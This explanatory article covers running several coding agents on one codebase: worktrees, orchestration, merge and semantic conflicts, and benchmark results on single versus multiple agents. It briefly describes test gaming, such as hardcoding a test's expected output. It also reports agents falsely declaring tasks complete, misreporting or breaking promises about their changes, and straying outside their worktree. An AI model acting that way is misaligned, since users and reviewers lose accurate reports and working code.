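# Coding agents working in parallel on one codebase: combining, choosing and verifying their changes

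## What does it mean to run several coding agents on one codebase?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results until it reports that a task is done. Several tools now let a programmer run more than one agent on the same codebase, the source code from which a team builds its program. The agents may all attempt the same task, so that someone can keep the best result, or each may take a different task. Either way, several finished changes can arrive at about the same time, and a person or a program has to decide which ones go into the product and check whether they still work once combined.

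### The agent's loop

A language model by itself can only answer with text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns it into an agent by giving it tools to open files, search for words, replace lines and run commands. The model names a tool, the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then chooses its next step. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides this loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. An agent asked to fix failing tests, for instance, might run the test suite, read the error messages, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again, repeating the loop if any still fail.

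According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. Nothing external confirms that judgment, so the user then has to check whether the code works.

The model is also limited to the text that fits in its context window, which is the amount it can process at once. According to Anthropic, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary as the window fills up, and detailed early instructions may be lost. Each new session starts without the history of earlier ones, so by default two parallel agents do not have access to each other's conversations. Claude Code can undo an agent's file edits, but not a command's effects on a database or a live website.

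### From request to merge

For example, a sports club might have a program that prints its list of members, with a function called `sort_names` that puts the names in order. Computers compare letters by their numeric codes, and capitals have lower codes than lowercase letters, so "Zoe" comes before "adam". The club wants the function to ignore case and to have an option to sort from Z to A.

The code is stored in a repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. The agreed version is on a main branch, and new work is done on other branches that are merged into it later. When the club's programmer hands over the task, the tool makes a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository on its own branch, and the agent runs its loop there. The agent's edits form a patch, also called a diff, which turns one state of the code into another. A patch marks removed lines with a minus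 sign and added lines with a plus sign.

```diff
-def sort_names(names):
-    return sorted(names)
+def sort_names(names, descending=False):
+    return sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)
```

Next come automated tests, short programs that call the function on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. One might pass in Zoe, adam and Bea and check that the function returns adam, Bea, Zoe. The agent runs the tests inside its loop, and many teams have a server run them again once there is a pull request, a proposal to merge the patch into the shared code. A colleague reads the patch in the pull request and asks for corrections or approves it, and somebody merges it into main. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a similar process for an agent that works on GitHub, a site where teams keep their repositories. The agent gets its own temporary environment,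 where it changes code on a branch and can run the tests. It can open exactly one pull request per task, and its sessions time out after 59 minutes.

Errors can enter at nearly every step. The request can be ambiguous, since "ignore case" could mean always or only when the caller asks for it. The patch above always ignores case, which changes the order for any part of the program that relied on the old one. If the agent misreads the task and then writes its own test, it may well build the same misreading into both the patch and the test, and the test will pass. Main may also have changed while the agent was working, so a patch that worked with the earlier code can break the current code.

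Developers can catch mistakes in the test runs, when reading the pull request, and in one more test run after the merge. Superset makes software for running agents side by side. Its guide *Run three AI coding tasks in parallel, then review each change* tells reviewers to look for unexpected files, read edits outside the scope of the request, check the exact test command and its output, and treat a skipped test as an open question.

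An agent can run visible tests while it works, but hidden tests are withheld from it and used only to judge the result. Hiding tests helps catch test gaming, which is making tests pass by means that do not accomplish the task. Many papers call this reward hacking. In the club's case, an agent could add a line that returns adam, Bea, Zoe whenever it receives exactly those three names, and leave the rest of the function unchanged. The visible test would pass, but the members' list would still be wrong. A hidden test with other names would expose the problem, and so would a colleague who read the patch. But a team can also merge a change based on the tests alone. A change is unreviewed if no person other than its author examined it before it was merged.

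### What a worktree separates

Two agents in one folder would overwrite each other's files, and one agent's half-finished edit could break the other's test run. Git worktrees solve both problems. Anthropic describes each worktree as having its own files and branch while sharing the repository's history with the others. Git also refuses to open one branch in two worktrees at once. According to OpenAI's *Worktrees*, this is because commands from both could move the branch in conflicting ways and lose work.

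The isolation is incomplete even for files. Claude Code blocks an agent's edits to the user's main copy and blocks commands that run there. But Anthropic notes that these checks do not track which files a command writes, so an ordinary copy command can still put a file in the main copy.

Agents are even less separated outside the files. Superset points out that a worktree doesn't come with its own database or port (the numbered address at which a running program listens), and doesn't raise the usage limit set by the model's provider. Suppose two agents test the club's program against the same database, and one empties the table of members while the other is counting them. The agent that is counting sees a failure its patch didn't cause, and may "fix" code that was fine. If both agents start the club's website on the same port, only one copy will run. Teams have to give each worktree its own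 port and test data.

A new worktree also lacks files that Git does not track, such as a local file of passwords and settings, so somebody has to copy them over and install the libraries the program needs. For projects where only one instance of the program can run, OpenAI provides a command that moves the agent's conversation and code back into the user's normal working copy.

Most importantly, a worktree cannot stop two agents from making incompatible decisions. Superset warns against rewriting an interface in one worktree while an agent in another writes tests for the old version, and adds that two tasks can depend on each other even if they change different files.

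### Three ways to arrange the work

Suppose the club's programmer gives the whole request to three agents at once and plans to keep one answer. This is best-of-N, in which N agents attempt the same task independently and a selector (a person, a test suite or a model) chooses which attempt to keep. One agent writes the patch shown above. Another converts every name to lowercase before sorting and returns the converted names, so Zoe is listed as "zoe". The third adds the Z-to-A option but does nothing about case. The patches don't have to fit together, because only one is kept, and the outcome depends on how well the selector can tell them apart. A test suite whose sample names are all lowercase would pass all three.

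The programmer could also leave the planning to an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a job, assigns the parts to other agents and collects their work. Suppose it gives the change to letter case to one agent and the Z-to-A option to another. Both agents then rewrite the line `return sorted(names)`. This causes a textual conflict, meaning that two patches change the same lines and Git cannot merge them automatically. Git reports the conflict, and somebody has to write a line that does both jobs. A better plan would have given `sort_names` to one agent and the page that prints the list to the other. Much larger agent runs also require deciding how to divide the work.

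Many teams have no common plan. Ana asks her agent to make the sorting ignore case. Ben, who has not spoken to Ana, asks his for a list from Z to A. His agent leaves `sort_names` alone and writes a new function in a new file that sorts by letter codes in reverse, which was correct for the code Ben started from. The two patches share no lines, each passes its tests, and Git merges them without a conflict. The club's list now runs adam, Bea, Zoe from A to Z and adam, Zoe, Bea from Z to A, so adam comes first in both.

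This is a semantic conflict, in which two patches merge cleanly but the combined program is wrong. Superset recommends merging accepted branches one at a time and running the relevant tests on the combined code after each merge. That is sound advice, but it would not help here unless someone had written a test that compares the two lists. Ana's tests cover only her function and Ben's cover only his, so both sets still pass.

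Unlike Ana or Ben, an orchestrator can see both halves of the job, but it can still give instructions that lead to the same mistake.

### How the tools took this up

Programmers ran agents in parallel before their tools had a built-in feature for it. Willison (2025) wrote in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* on 5 October that engineers had been telling him for a while that they ran several agents at once. He had doubted that this was useful, because he already found it hard to review one agent's work fast enough. He had since come to find it useful for research questions, small maintenance jobs and work he had specified closely. He gave each agent a fresh copy of the repository, while others used worktrees.

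The code editor Cursor made it a product feature in the same month. Version 2.0, announced in Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, let a user run up to eight agents on a single prompt, each in an isolated copy of the codebase, either in a worktree or on a remote machine. The agents made competing attempts at the same task. In the Cursor forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?*, several people said they would rather split a finished plan among the agents, and one objected that every extra attempt meant another round of reviewing.

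Cursor has since rebuilt the feature. In *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill*, a conference talk, Cursor engineer Gomes (2026) describes replacing about 15,000 lines of code with roughly 200 lines of written instructions to the model. The old code prevented an agent from touching files outside its worktree. The new instructions tell it to stay inside, but Gomes concedes that over a long session a model can stop following them and start changing the main copy. In return, a parent agent can now compare the rival results and, if the user wants, combine parts of them. Cursor introduced the command for this, `/best-of-n`, with version 3. According to Cursor's *Worktrees*, the main copy stays unchanged until the user picks a winner and applies it. A later release, covered in Cursor's *Model controls, spend management, and usage analytics*, added the division of labour that forum users had asked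 for, with a `/multitask` command that splits a larger task among several agents.

Claude Code mainly supports dividing work among agents. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* lists helpers that report back to one main session, a screen for dispatching independent background sessions, scripts that direct many agents, and teams of agents under a lead. The `/batch` command splits one large change among 5 to 30 agents. Each agent works in its own worktree and opens its own pull request, so someone may have to read up to 30 of them.

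The teams are experimental and off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how the lead writes tasks to a shared list and the other agents claim them. Agents cannot claim a task that depends on another until that other task is complete. Team members do not get separate worktrees, so the lead or the user has to give each a different set of files. A user can also require members to submit a plan before they edit anything, but the software approves the plan on arrival without the lead reviewing it.

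OpenAI's Codex app is built around independent tasks, each normally with its own worktree. Because these copies take up disk space, the app keeps only the 15 most recent by default. On GitHub, team members can run several sessions in one repository and choose Copilot, Claude or Codex for each, according to GitHub's *About agent management*. They can also give the same request to more than one of these agents, as Help Net Security's *GitHub enables multi-agent AI coding inside repository workflows* reported. When Claude or Codex writes the code, GitHub automatically scans it for security problems and tries to fix them before the pull request is final, according to GitHub's *About third-party coding agents*.

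## How is work divided among agents, and does it produce better software?

Agents sharing one large job need some way to avoid duplicating work or building parts that don't fit together. In 2026, Anthropic reported on experiments with this using 16 agents, and Cursor on experiments using several hundred at a time. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither gives a measured score for a single agent doing the same job. Two research teams have since compared single agents with groups on public benchmarks, and found mostly modest gains from extra agents at several times the cost.

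### How Cursor arrived at planners and workers

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the arrangements of agents that Cursor tried in turn on a test project, a web browser written from scratch. Lin first asked a single agent to plan the browser and kept telling it to continue. The agent lost track of the work and often stopped to report success when it was far from finished. He then had an agent list the parts that could be built in parallel, and started an agent on each by hand. This got more done, but the results were hardly better, partly because the agents couldn't communicate.

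The next setup used a group of agents with equal status, which all read and updated one shared file showing who was working on what. An agent had to lock the file before writing to it, which kept the others out until it released the lock. Agents held the lock too long or never released it, so 20 agents spent most of their time waiting and produced only as much as one to three. Removing the locks reduced the waiting but not the confusion. The agents also chose small, safe changes, so none took on the difficult parts of the browser.

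Cursor then gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote down the approach and what the agents had to deliver. An executor took charge of the plan and gave tasks to workers, which wrote the code. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether the job was complete or needed another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker held up the others, and the plan could not change during a round when a worker found a new problem.

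To make the system more flexible, Cursor let the executor do its own planning and later removed the judge. The executor then had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge it and decide when the job was done. It began to pause at random, stop other agents, write code itself and declare the work complete too early. Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs at once.

The final design works as follows:

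1. A root planner studies the current code and breaks the user's request into specific tasks. It writes no code.
2. If one part of the job is large, the planner starts a subplanner that is responsible only for that part. A subplanner can start further subplanners.
3. A worker takes one task and completes it in its own copy of the repository, without contact with other workers.
4. The worker writes a report on what it did, where it departed from the task and what concerns remain. The report goes to the planner that requested the work.
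5. That planner fetches the latest code and issues more tasks if it finds any are needed.

For a time, Cursor also used an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all finished work and merged it. Hundreds of workers had to wait for this one agent. Changing its instructions didn't help enough, so Cursor removed it.

Cursor also stopped requiring the code to be fully correct at every commit (a recorded change in Git's history). A single typo could stall the whole run under that rule, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Once Cursor dropped the rule, agents could commit code while some errors remained and leave other agents to fix them. Lin calls the resulting error rate "small and constant" but gives no number. He suggests having an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair it before release, since the shared version may rarely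 be free of errors.

The run lasted a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, with no human intervention after it started. Cursor later acknowledged that the browser was far from polished software.

### Why Cursor replaced Git

Git uses locks to stop two programs from changing the same repository data at once. According to Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, this works for one developer but not for hundreds of agents, so Cursor wrote its own version control system. The peak rate rose from about 1,000 commits an hour to about 1,000 a second. Cursor also wrote the system to handle collisions between changes. These first show up in version control because every change passes through it, so Cursor built several of its remedies there.

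Some of the collisions are disagreements about design. Two planners that don't know about each other may build the same feature in two different ways, much as Ana's and Ben's agents did with the club's sorting function. Cursor now instructs planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no question is settled in two parts of the job. Agents record the decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision refers to its document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them. A separate agent resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

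Very large files also caused trouble, because many agents added to them and none was responsible for their size. Workers can now flag such a file, and the system blocks new commits until an outside agent has split it.

Cursor compared its old and new systems by having each rebuild the SQLite database engine from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor graded the results with a hidden suite of millions of database queries. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, depending on which models it used, and the old system passed between 11% and 77%. All of the new system's runs eventually reached 100%.

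Commit counts were a poor measure of progress. With Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, within two hours. It had also produced three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. The old system committed about 70 times as fast as the new one, which implies about 1,000 commits in two hours for the new system. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts over its full four hours and reached 80% on the test suite.

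Coordination also affected the size of the program. With Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of engine code and the new one wrote 9,908.

Using GPT-5.5 for both planning and coding cost $10,565. Using Opus 4.8 to plan and the cheaper Composer 2.5 to write the code cost $1,339, with similar quality by Cursor's measure. The experiment shows that the new system coordinates agents better than the old one, but not whether one agent could have done as well, because Cursor did not report a score for a single agent on this task.

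### A compiler written by 16 agents

Anthropic's experiment had no planner. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents using Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository, and a simple loop started a new session whenever the last one ended.

An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to a folder in the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim, and the other agent had to choose another task. After finishing, an agent fetched and merged the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. These files were also locks, but they worked much better than Cursor's. One likely reason is that each lock covered a single task, so an agent could move on to another task instead of waiting.

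The agents used tests to decide what to work on. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because agents with a faulty test suite would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones, so he added automatic checks to stop commits that damaged working code.

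The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. This was one large task, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new one. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had compiled. Agents could then look for different bugs in different files.

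Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But Carlini reports that it relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on x86 processors, and that the code it produced with every optimization turned on was less efficient than GCC's with none. His attempts to fix the remaining problems often broke features that already worked.

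Outside experts were impressed by parts of the compiler but found further weaknesses in it. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the source code and its history. He called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation" and saw nothing new in its design. He thought several choices looked like attempts to pass the tests without solving the general problem. He expected the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its test suite, and reports in its bug tracker appeared to confirm this.

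He also found that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, which resembled that of existing compilers. Later agents could therefore extend a shared structure without first agreeing on one. A program without a familiar design might be much harder to divide among agents.

Derek Jones also ran small tests on the compiler and posted his results to a mailing list on system safety. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, he reports that it handled correct C programs well but was very poor at detecting semantic errors in incorrect ones. At least one optimization had no effect, even though the source contained code that was supposed to perform it.

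### One agent compared with several

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compares OpenAI's Codex on the same tasks with and without permission to use subagents, which are helpers that a main agent starts and directs. The company reports don't include this comparison. The main agent decided how many subagents to start and how to divide the work. All the agents edited the same folder, but each subagent had its own conversation.

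The researchers randomly drew ten easy, ten medium and ten hard tasks from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, an agent builds a Python library from a written description. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds an existing program and can run the original, called the reference program, to see how it behaves. On both benchmarks, a run's score is the share of hidden tests that its code passes. An agent worked until it reported that it was done, for at most four hours.

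| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents raised scores by about 1 to 5 percentage points but multiplied the average cost per task by 2.6 to 3.8, with all costs calculated at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. At equal cost, they scored no higher than a single agent on either benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, a single agent had reached 67.6% after spending $3, while the runs with subagents had not yet produced a program that passed any tests for that amount.

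With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. When the researchers repeated the comparison, the winner changed on 10 of the 30 tasks. Averaging over 30 tasks removes much of this noise, but a gain of 1.2 points could still be due to chance. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task, and the median gain was 1.5 points. Still, the subagents scored higher in all four comparisons, which is some evidence of a small benefit.

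In a smaller test with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, subagents raised the average on ten ProgramBench tasks from 90.7% to 95.5%, at 3.1 times the cost. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the average fell from 94.4% to 90.5% with subagents, mainly because the agents left out some necessary helper code in one task.

Subagents did not reliably save time either. They were quicker on NL2Repo, where tests check each module separately and can pass before the whole library exists. ProgramBench runs the complete program, so nothing passes until the main agent has connected the parts. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 40 minutes on ProgramBench with or without subagents.

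All of these programs were built from scratch, so the study provides little evidence about bug fixes or unrelated tasks. Most bug fixes change only a few lines, which leaves little to divide. When agents are given unrelated tasks, their work doesn't need to form one program.

### Where the gain came from

On ProgramBench, subagents helped most on the hard tasks. Lyu and his colleagues suggest three possible causes: agents checking their own work, starting with a fresh context and writing more modular code.

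Single agents often stopped as soon as one of their own checks passed, even though many hidden tests still failed. While rebuilding skeema, a database tool, the agents never connected their program to a database. On another task, atlas, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, while a run with subagents reached 77%.

The researchers then gave a single agent an additional instruction, essentially one sentence long. It told the agent to explore all the reference program's commands and input formats before writing any code, and to check its program against the recorded results before finishing. The single agent's score on atlas rose to 75%. Over 16 hard tasks, the instruction raised scores by an average of 6.7 points, compared with 8.8 for subagents. It increased the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for subagents.

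The instruction was less dependable than the averages suggest. Its median gain was only 1.3 points, against 4.9 for subagents, so much of the benefit came from a few tasks. It also did little for newer models and did not help GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness. NL2Repo has no reference program, so the researchers told an agent to check every example in the description instead, and the agent's score fell on all four tasks they tried.

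The number of checks doesn't fully explain the gain from subagents either. Differential tests run two programs on the same input and compare their outputs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the median number of these tests was 15.3 for a single agent and 17 with subagents. The choice of tests may have mattered more than their number, but Lyu and colleagues did not measure how much of each program the checks covered.

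Newer agents worked longer before stopping. On the 16 hard tasks, the average score of a single agent rose from 56.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 73.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol, while the average gain from subagents fell from 8.8 to 2.8 points. The researchers infer that better agents need subagents less, which is plausible, but the trend depends on the tasks and the type of average used. On the ten hard tasks in the random draw, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points across the three models.

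To test both setups without early stopping, the researchers kept them working on three hard tasks, with the single agent running for up to 20 hours. The single agent's progress slowed as its conversation grew. The researchers then compared two ways of continuing from its code. One agent resumed the old conversation, and another started with an empty one and cleared it every three hours.

The fresh sessions made faster progress than the resumed ones during the first hour in all six comparisons (three tasks with each of two models). The resumed session later caught up in most of them. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol working on delta, a program that displays the differences between files. The resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. Fresh sessions checked a wider range of features and passed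 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. Starting subagents on the same code brought quicker gains, but no better score than the fresh single sessions for the same money.

The evidence for modular code is weaker because it comes from observation rather than a direct test. On delta, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the multi-agent setup produced 22 files. Delta was also the only one of the three tasks where several agents finished clearly ahead at equal cost. Giving a single agent the same instruction to split the work into modules accounted for at most a quarter of the difference after four hours. The rest of the lead might have come from the modular code or from something else about having several agents.

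### How the combined code broke

Groups of agents also damaged working code more often and more severely than single agents did in these long runs. Two of the 30 multi-agent runs ended with a program that would not build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

Much of the damage came from edits to code that every input passes through. On solar, a compiler for the language Solidity, the main agent added an error check that rejected any quoted text followed by a line break. Import lines, which bring in code from other files, all have that form, so the compiler stopped accepting them, and nearly 140 hidden tests that had passed now failed. The agent ran 27 checks after the edit, but all of them used one-line programs and none exposed the problem. Two other multi-agent runs on solar also finished behind the single agent, though mainly because of tests they had never passed.

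In an extra case the researchers added, an interpreter for the programming language Lua, the failure came from how the main agent divided the work. It wrote the core itself and assigned each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of those libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running. No agent provided that access, because it was not part of the core's task or any library's. The single agent passed 76 tests that the group failed, and 69 of them depended on this access. Cursor's rule that no two planners may settle the same question would not have prevented this, because no agent had settled the question.

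### Which work to give to extra agents

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found larger gains when they ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks with their own harness. A lead agent could assign its workers planning, coding, checking or all three. In the main experiments, they used GPT-5.6 Sol and ran each setup three times.

A single agent with minimal instructions scored 52.1%. Telling it to plan, write and then verify the program raised the score to 57.7% and the cost per task from $0.24 to $0.38. A team that shared all three stages reached about 63% but cost $2.29 to $2.55. When workers helped only with planning, the team scored about the same for roughly half that price. Better instructions alone therefore produced about half of the improvement for a small part of the extra cost.

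Planning here mostly meant running the reference program to find out what it did. Each additional planner found new information, which may explain why scores kept rising as the researchers increased the number of planners from two to sixteen. Adding coding workers helped only up to four. More coding workers divided the program into smaller pieces, but the lead ran only five or six final checks against the reference program, whether it had two modules to combine or sixteen. When a benchmark already supplied the file layout and function outlines, help with coding was more useful than help with planning.

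Like Lyu and colleagues' findings on checking, this result suggests that an agent benefits from learning more about the original program. But Samway and colleagues saw the largest gains on easy tasks, while Lyu's group saw them on hard ones. One possible reason is that Samway's single agents used a medium reasoning setting and finished in about two minutes, while Lyu's used a much higher setting and took 39. A quick attempt may miss easy problems that a longer one would solve. Samway's team also did not give the single agent the same budget as the groups, so their larger gains do not contradict Lyu's result with equal budgets.

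Cheaper models were useful for planning but not for coding. A team led by GPT-5.6 Sol, with 16 planners using the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, scored within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less. When Luna workers wrote code, the team scored lower than a single Sol agent with the same instructions. Lyu's group also found that using Luna subagents led to a lower final score than using one Sol agent.

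Cursor's SQLite runs seem to show the opposite, since cheap workers wrote nearly all the code. Those workers may have had clearer tasks, and Cursor used reviewing agents to catch mistakes, but it didn't test the reviewers' effect separately.

In Samway's experiments, letting agents message one another left scores unchanged for Sol teams and lowered them by 7.1 points for one all-Luna setup. Most messages were reports to the lead, which would receive each worker's results anyway. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) reports a similar result for groups of Codex agents with a limited budget. The strategy that used as many parallel workers as possible spent much of its money on communication and did not produce more accurate code.

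## What goes wrong when separately written changes are combined?

The teams in those experiments shared one job, and a lead agent could see all of it. Often nobody sees all the work, as when Ana and Ben gave their agents separate requests and the fault appeared only after the merge. Several researchers have constructed such cases to find out how often agents get them wrong and what helps.

### A clean merge that fails

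Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, give a small example. One agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, which stores values by position. Another agent writes code that calls the function and expects a dictionary, which stores values under names. In the club's program, the two changes might look like this:

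```python
# members.py, written by Ana's agent
def find_member(number):
    row = read_row(number)
    return [row.name, row.phone]

# contact_page.py, written by Ben's agent
def phone_line(number):
    member = find_member(number)
    return "Phone: " + member["phone"]
```

Both requests mentioned a function called `find_member`, but neither specified its return type. Ana's agent tests that the function returns Zoe's name and number as a list. Ben's agent doesn't have Ana's function yet, so its test uses a stand-in that returns a dictionary, and both tests pass.

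To merge the branches, Git finds their merge base, the latest commit they have in common, and compares each branch with it. Ana's and Ben's changes are in different files, so Git combines them without running the code. The old tests still pass because Ben's test still uses the stand-in. When someone opens the contact page, Python looks for an entry called "phone" in a list and stops with an error. Only an integration test, which runs the page together with the real function, would have caught this before release.

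A crash is easy to notice, and in a language that checks types in advance, the compiler would have rejected the list. But it would not catch the mistake if one agent stored prices in dollars and the other read them as cents.

Mediratta and colleagues call tasks like Ana's and Ben's complementary, because the two changes have to agree on something they share. In contradictory tasks, the agents change the same code in incompatible ways, although a third version could satisfy both requests. For example, one agent might add an argument to a function to select which fields to print, while another adds one in the same position to request compact output. Each version works alone, but correctly combined code needs two separate arguments.

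### Why the risk grows with the number of agents

Each of n agents can conflict with n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible conflicts, counting each pair once. Eight agents form 28 pairs. If, for illustration, each pair of patches has a 5% chance of conflicting, independently of the others, the chance of no conflicts is 0.95 to the power of 28, or about 24%. That leaves about a 76% chance of at least one conflict.

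| Agents | Pairs | Chance of at least one conflict (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 6 | 26% |
| 8 | 28 | 76% |
| 16 | 120 | 99.8% |

Real conflicts are not independent. An agent that renames a widely used function may conflict with all seven others, while seven agents working on unrelated pages may never conflict with each other. At the same average rate, this clustering means that more batches have no conflicts, but the batches that do have conflicts have more of them.

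The conflict rate depends on how much the tasks overlap. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, collected 577,045 pairs of agent-written pull requests that were open at the same time and found that only 7.4% of the pairs changed any file in common. They also repeated the merge for 5,936 accepted pairs that shared a source file, and Git reported a textual conflict in 21.1% of them. The rate was 5.0% for pairs with one source file in common and 24.0% for pairs with six or more. These figures exclude semantic conflicts.

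### Two agents with one feature each

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark of 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each is given one feature to add. They work in separate copies but can message each other. The researchers then merge the patches and run the tests for both features, and the task counts as a success only if every test passes. For comparison, a single agent implements both features. The features are small, with reference solutions that change 52 lines on average.

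| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

The paper rounds the results of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 working in pairs to 25%. It also reports the loss in several ways that are easy to confuse. The introduction describes a drop of "around 50%", meaning that pairs of agents solve roughly half as many tasks as one agent. The counts for all five models together give a relative loss of 46%, or 15 percentage points. An appendix gives 41%, averaged across levels of difficulty. The abstract reports an average drop of 30%, but the published totals don't match that figure as either a relative loss or a difference in percentage points,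 so the counts in the table are the safer guide.

A small extra experiment used more than two agents on 46 of the tasks. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. This drop was less steep than it would have been if every pair had succeeded independently at the two-agent rate, which would have given 32% with three agents and 10% with four.

Messages helped the agents avoid textual conflicts but did not otherwise help them succeed. With GPT-5, an ordinary Git merge successfully combined the changes in 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. After the researchers' automatic tools repaired simple conflicts, the share was 27.9% with or without messages. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating.

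Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. In one task, two agents had to extend an item-grouping function in the template library Jinja2. The first was adding an option for case-sensitive grouping, off by default, and the second an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers and files. The second agent added both options to avoid a merge conflict and reported that case-sensitive grouping was on by default. Neither agent corrected the mistake, and the task failed.

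The instructions may have encouraged this. They told agents to prevent merge conflicts, to name exact line ranges and to coordinate line by line, but they didn't mention default values or return types.

Agents' promises were also unreliable. In another task, an agent said it had added two parameters to a function, but one was missing after the merge. Its partner could not check the claim because it worked in a separate copy of the code. The researchers read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% to agents ignoring what their partner had clearly told them, 32% to broken or unverifiable commitments, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

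### Two agents that are unaware of each other

ParallACT, a benchmark by Mediratta and colleagues, gives agents separate requests and, in its basic setup, no sign that another agent exists, whereas CooperBench agents know they have a partner. Each of ParallACT's 155 tasks pairs a request from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real programming problems, with a new one that a different developer might plausibly have made. The researchers wrote 27 of the new requests by hand, and GPT-5.6 Sol generated the other 128.

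One contradictory task concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, that checks whether a name is valid. The first request tightens the rules, for example by rejecting accented letters. The second adds an option to accept names with dots in them, such as `foo.bar`. Two Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel. One rewrote the body of the function, and the other added the option to the old body. Each patch passed its own tests, but Git could not merge them, and other ways of combining them failed the tests. When the second agent instead started from the first agent's finished code, the result passed all the tests.

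The researchers tested Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 85 of the 155 tasks. They ran all 155 with three open-weight models, each in both Claude Code and Codex, and the open-weight columns below average these six combinations. Each figure is the percentage of tasks in which the combined code satisfied both requests.

| Setup | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
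|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Parallel, aware of each other | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| Parallel, free messaging | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Parallel, messages at checkpoints | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| Parallel, messages and partner's request | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |
| One after the other | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
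| Two alternating turns each | 50 | 80 | 52 | 70 |

The reported pass rates imply that, in 62% of the contradictory tasks, both of the unaware agents wrote patches that passed their own tests. Most of these pairs failed only when combined, so poor coding does not explain the drop from 62% to 16%. When the researchers also let each agent debug against the tests for its own request, nearly all the patches passed on their own, but only 38% of the combined programs worked. A single agent that could use both sets of tests reached 98%.

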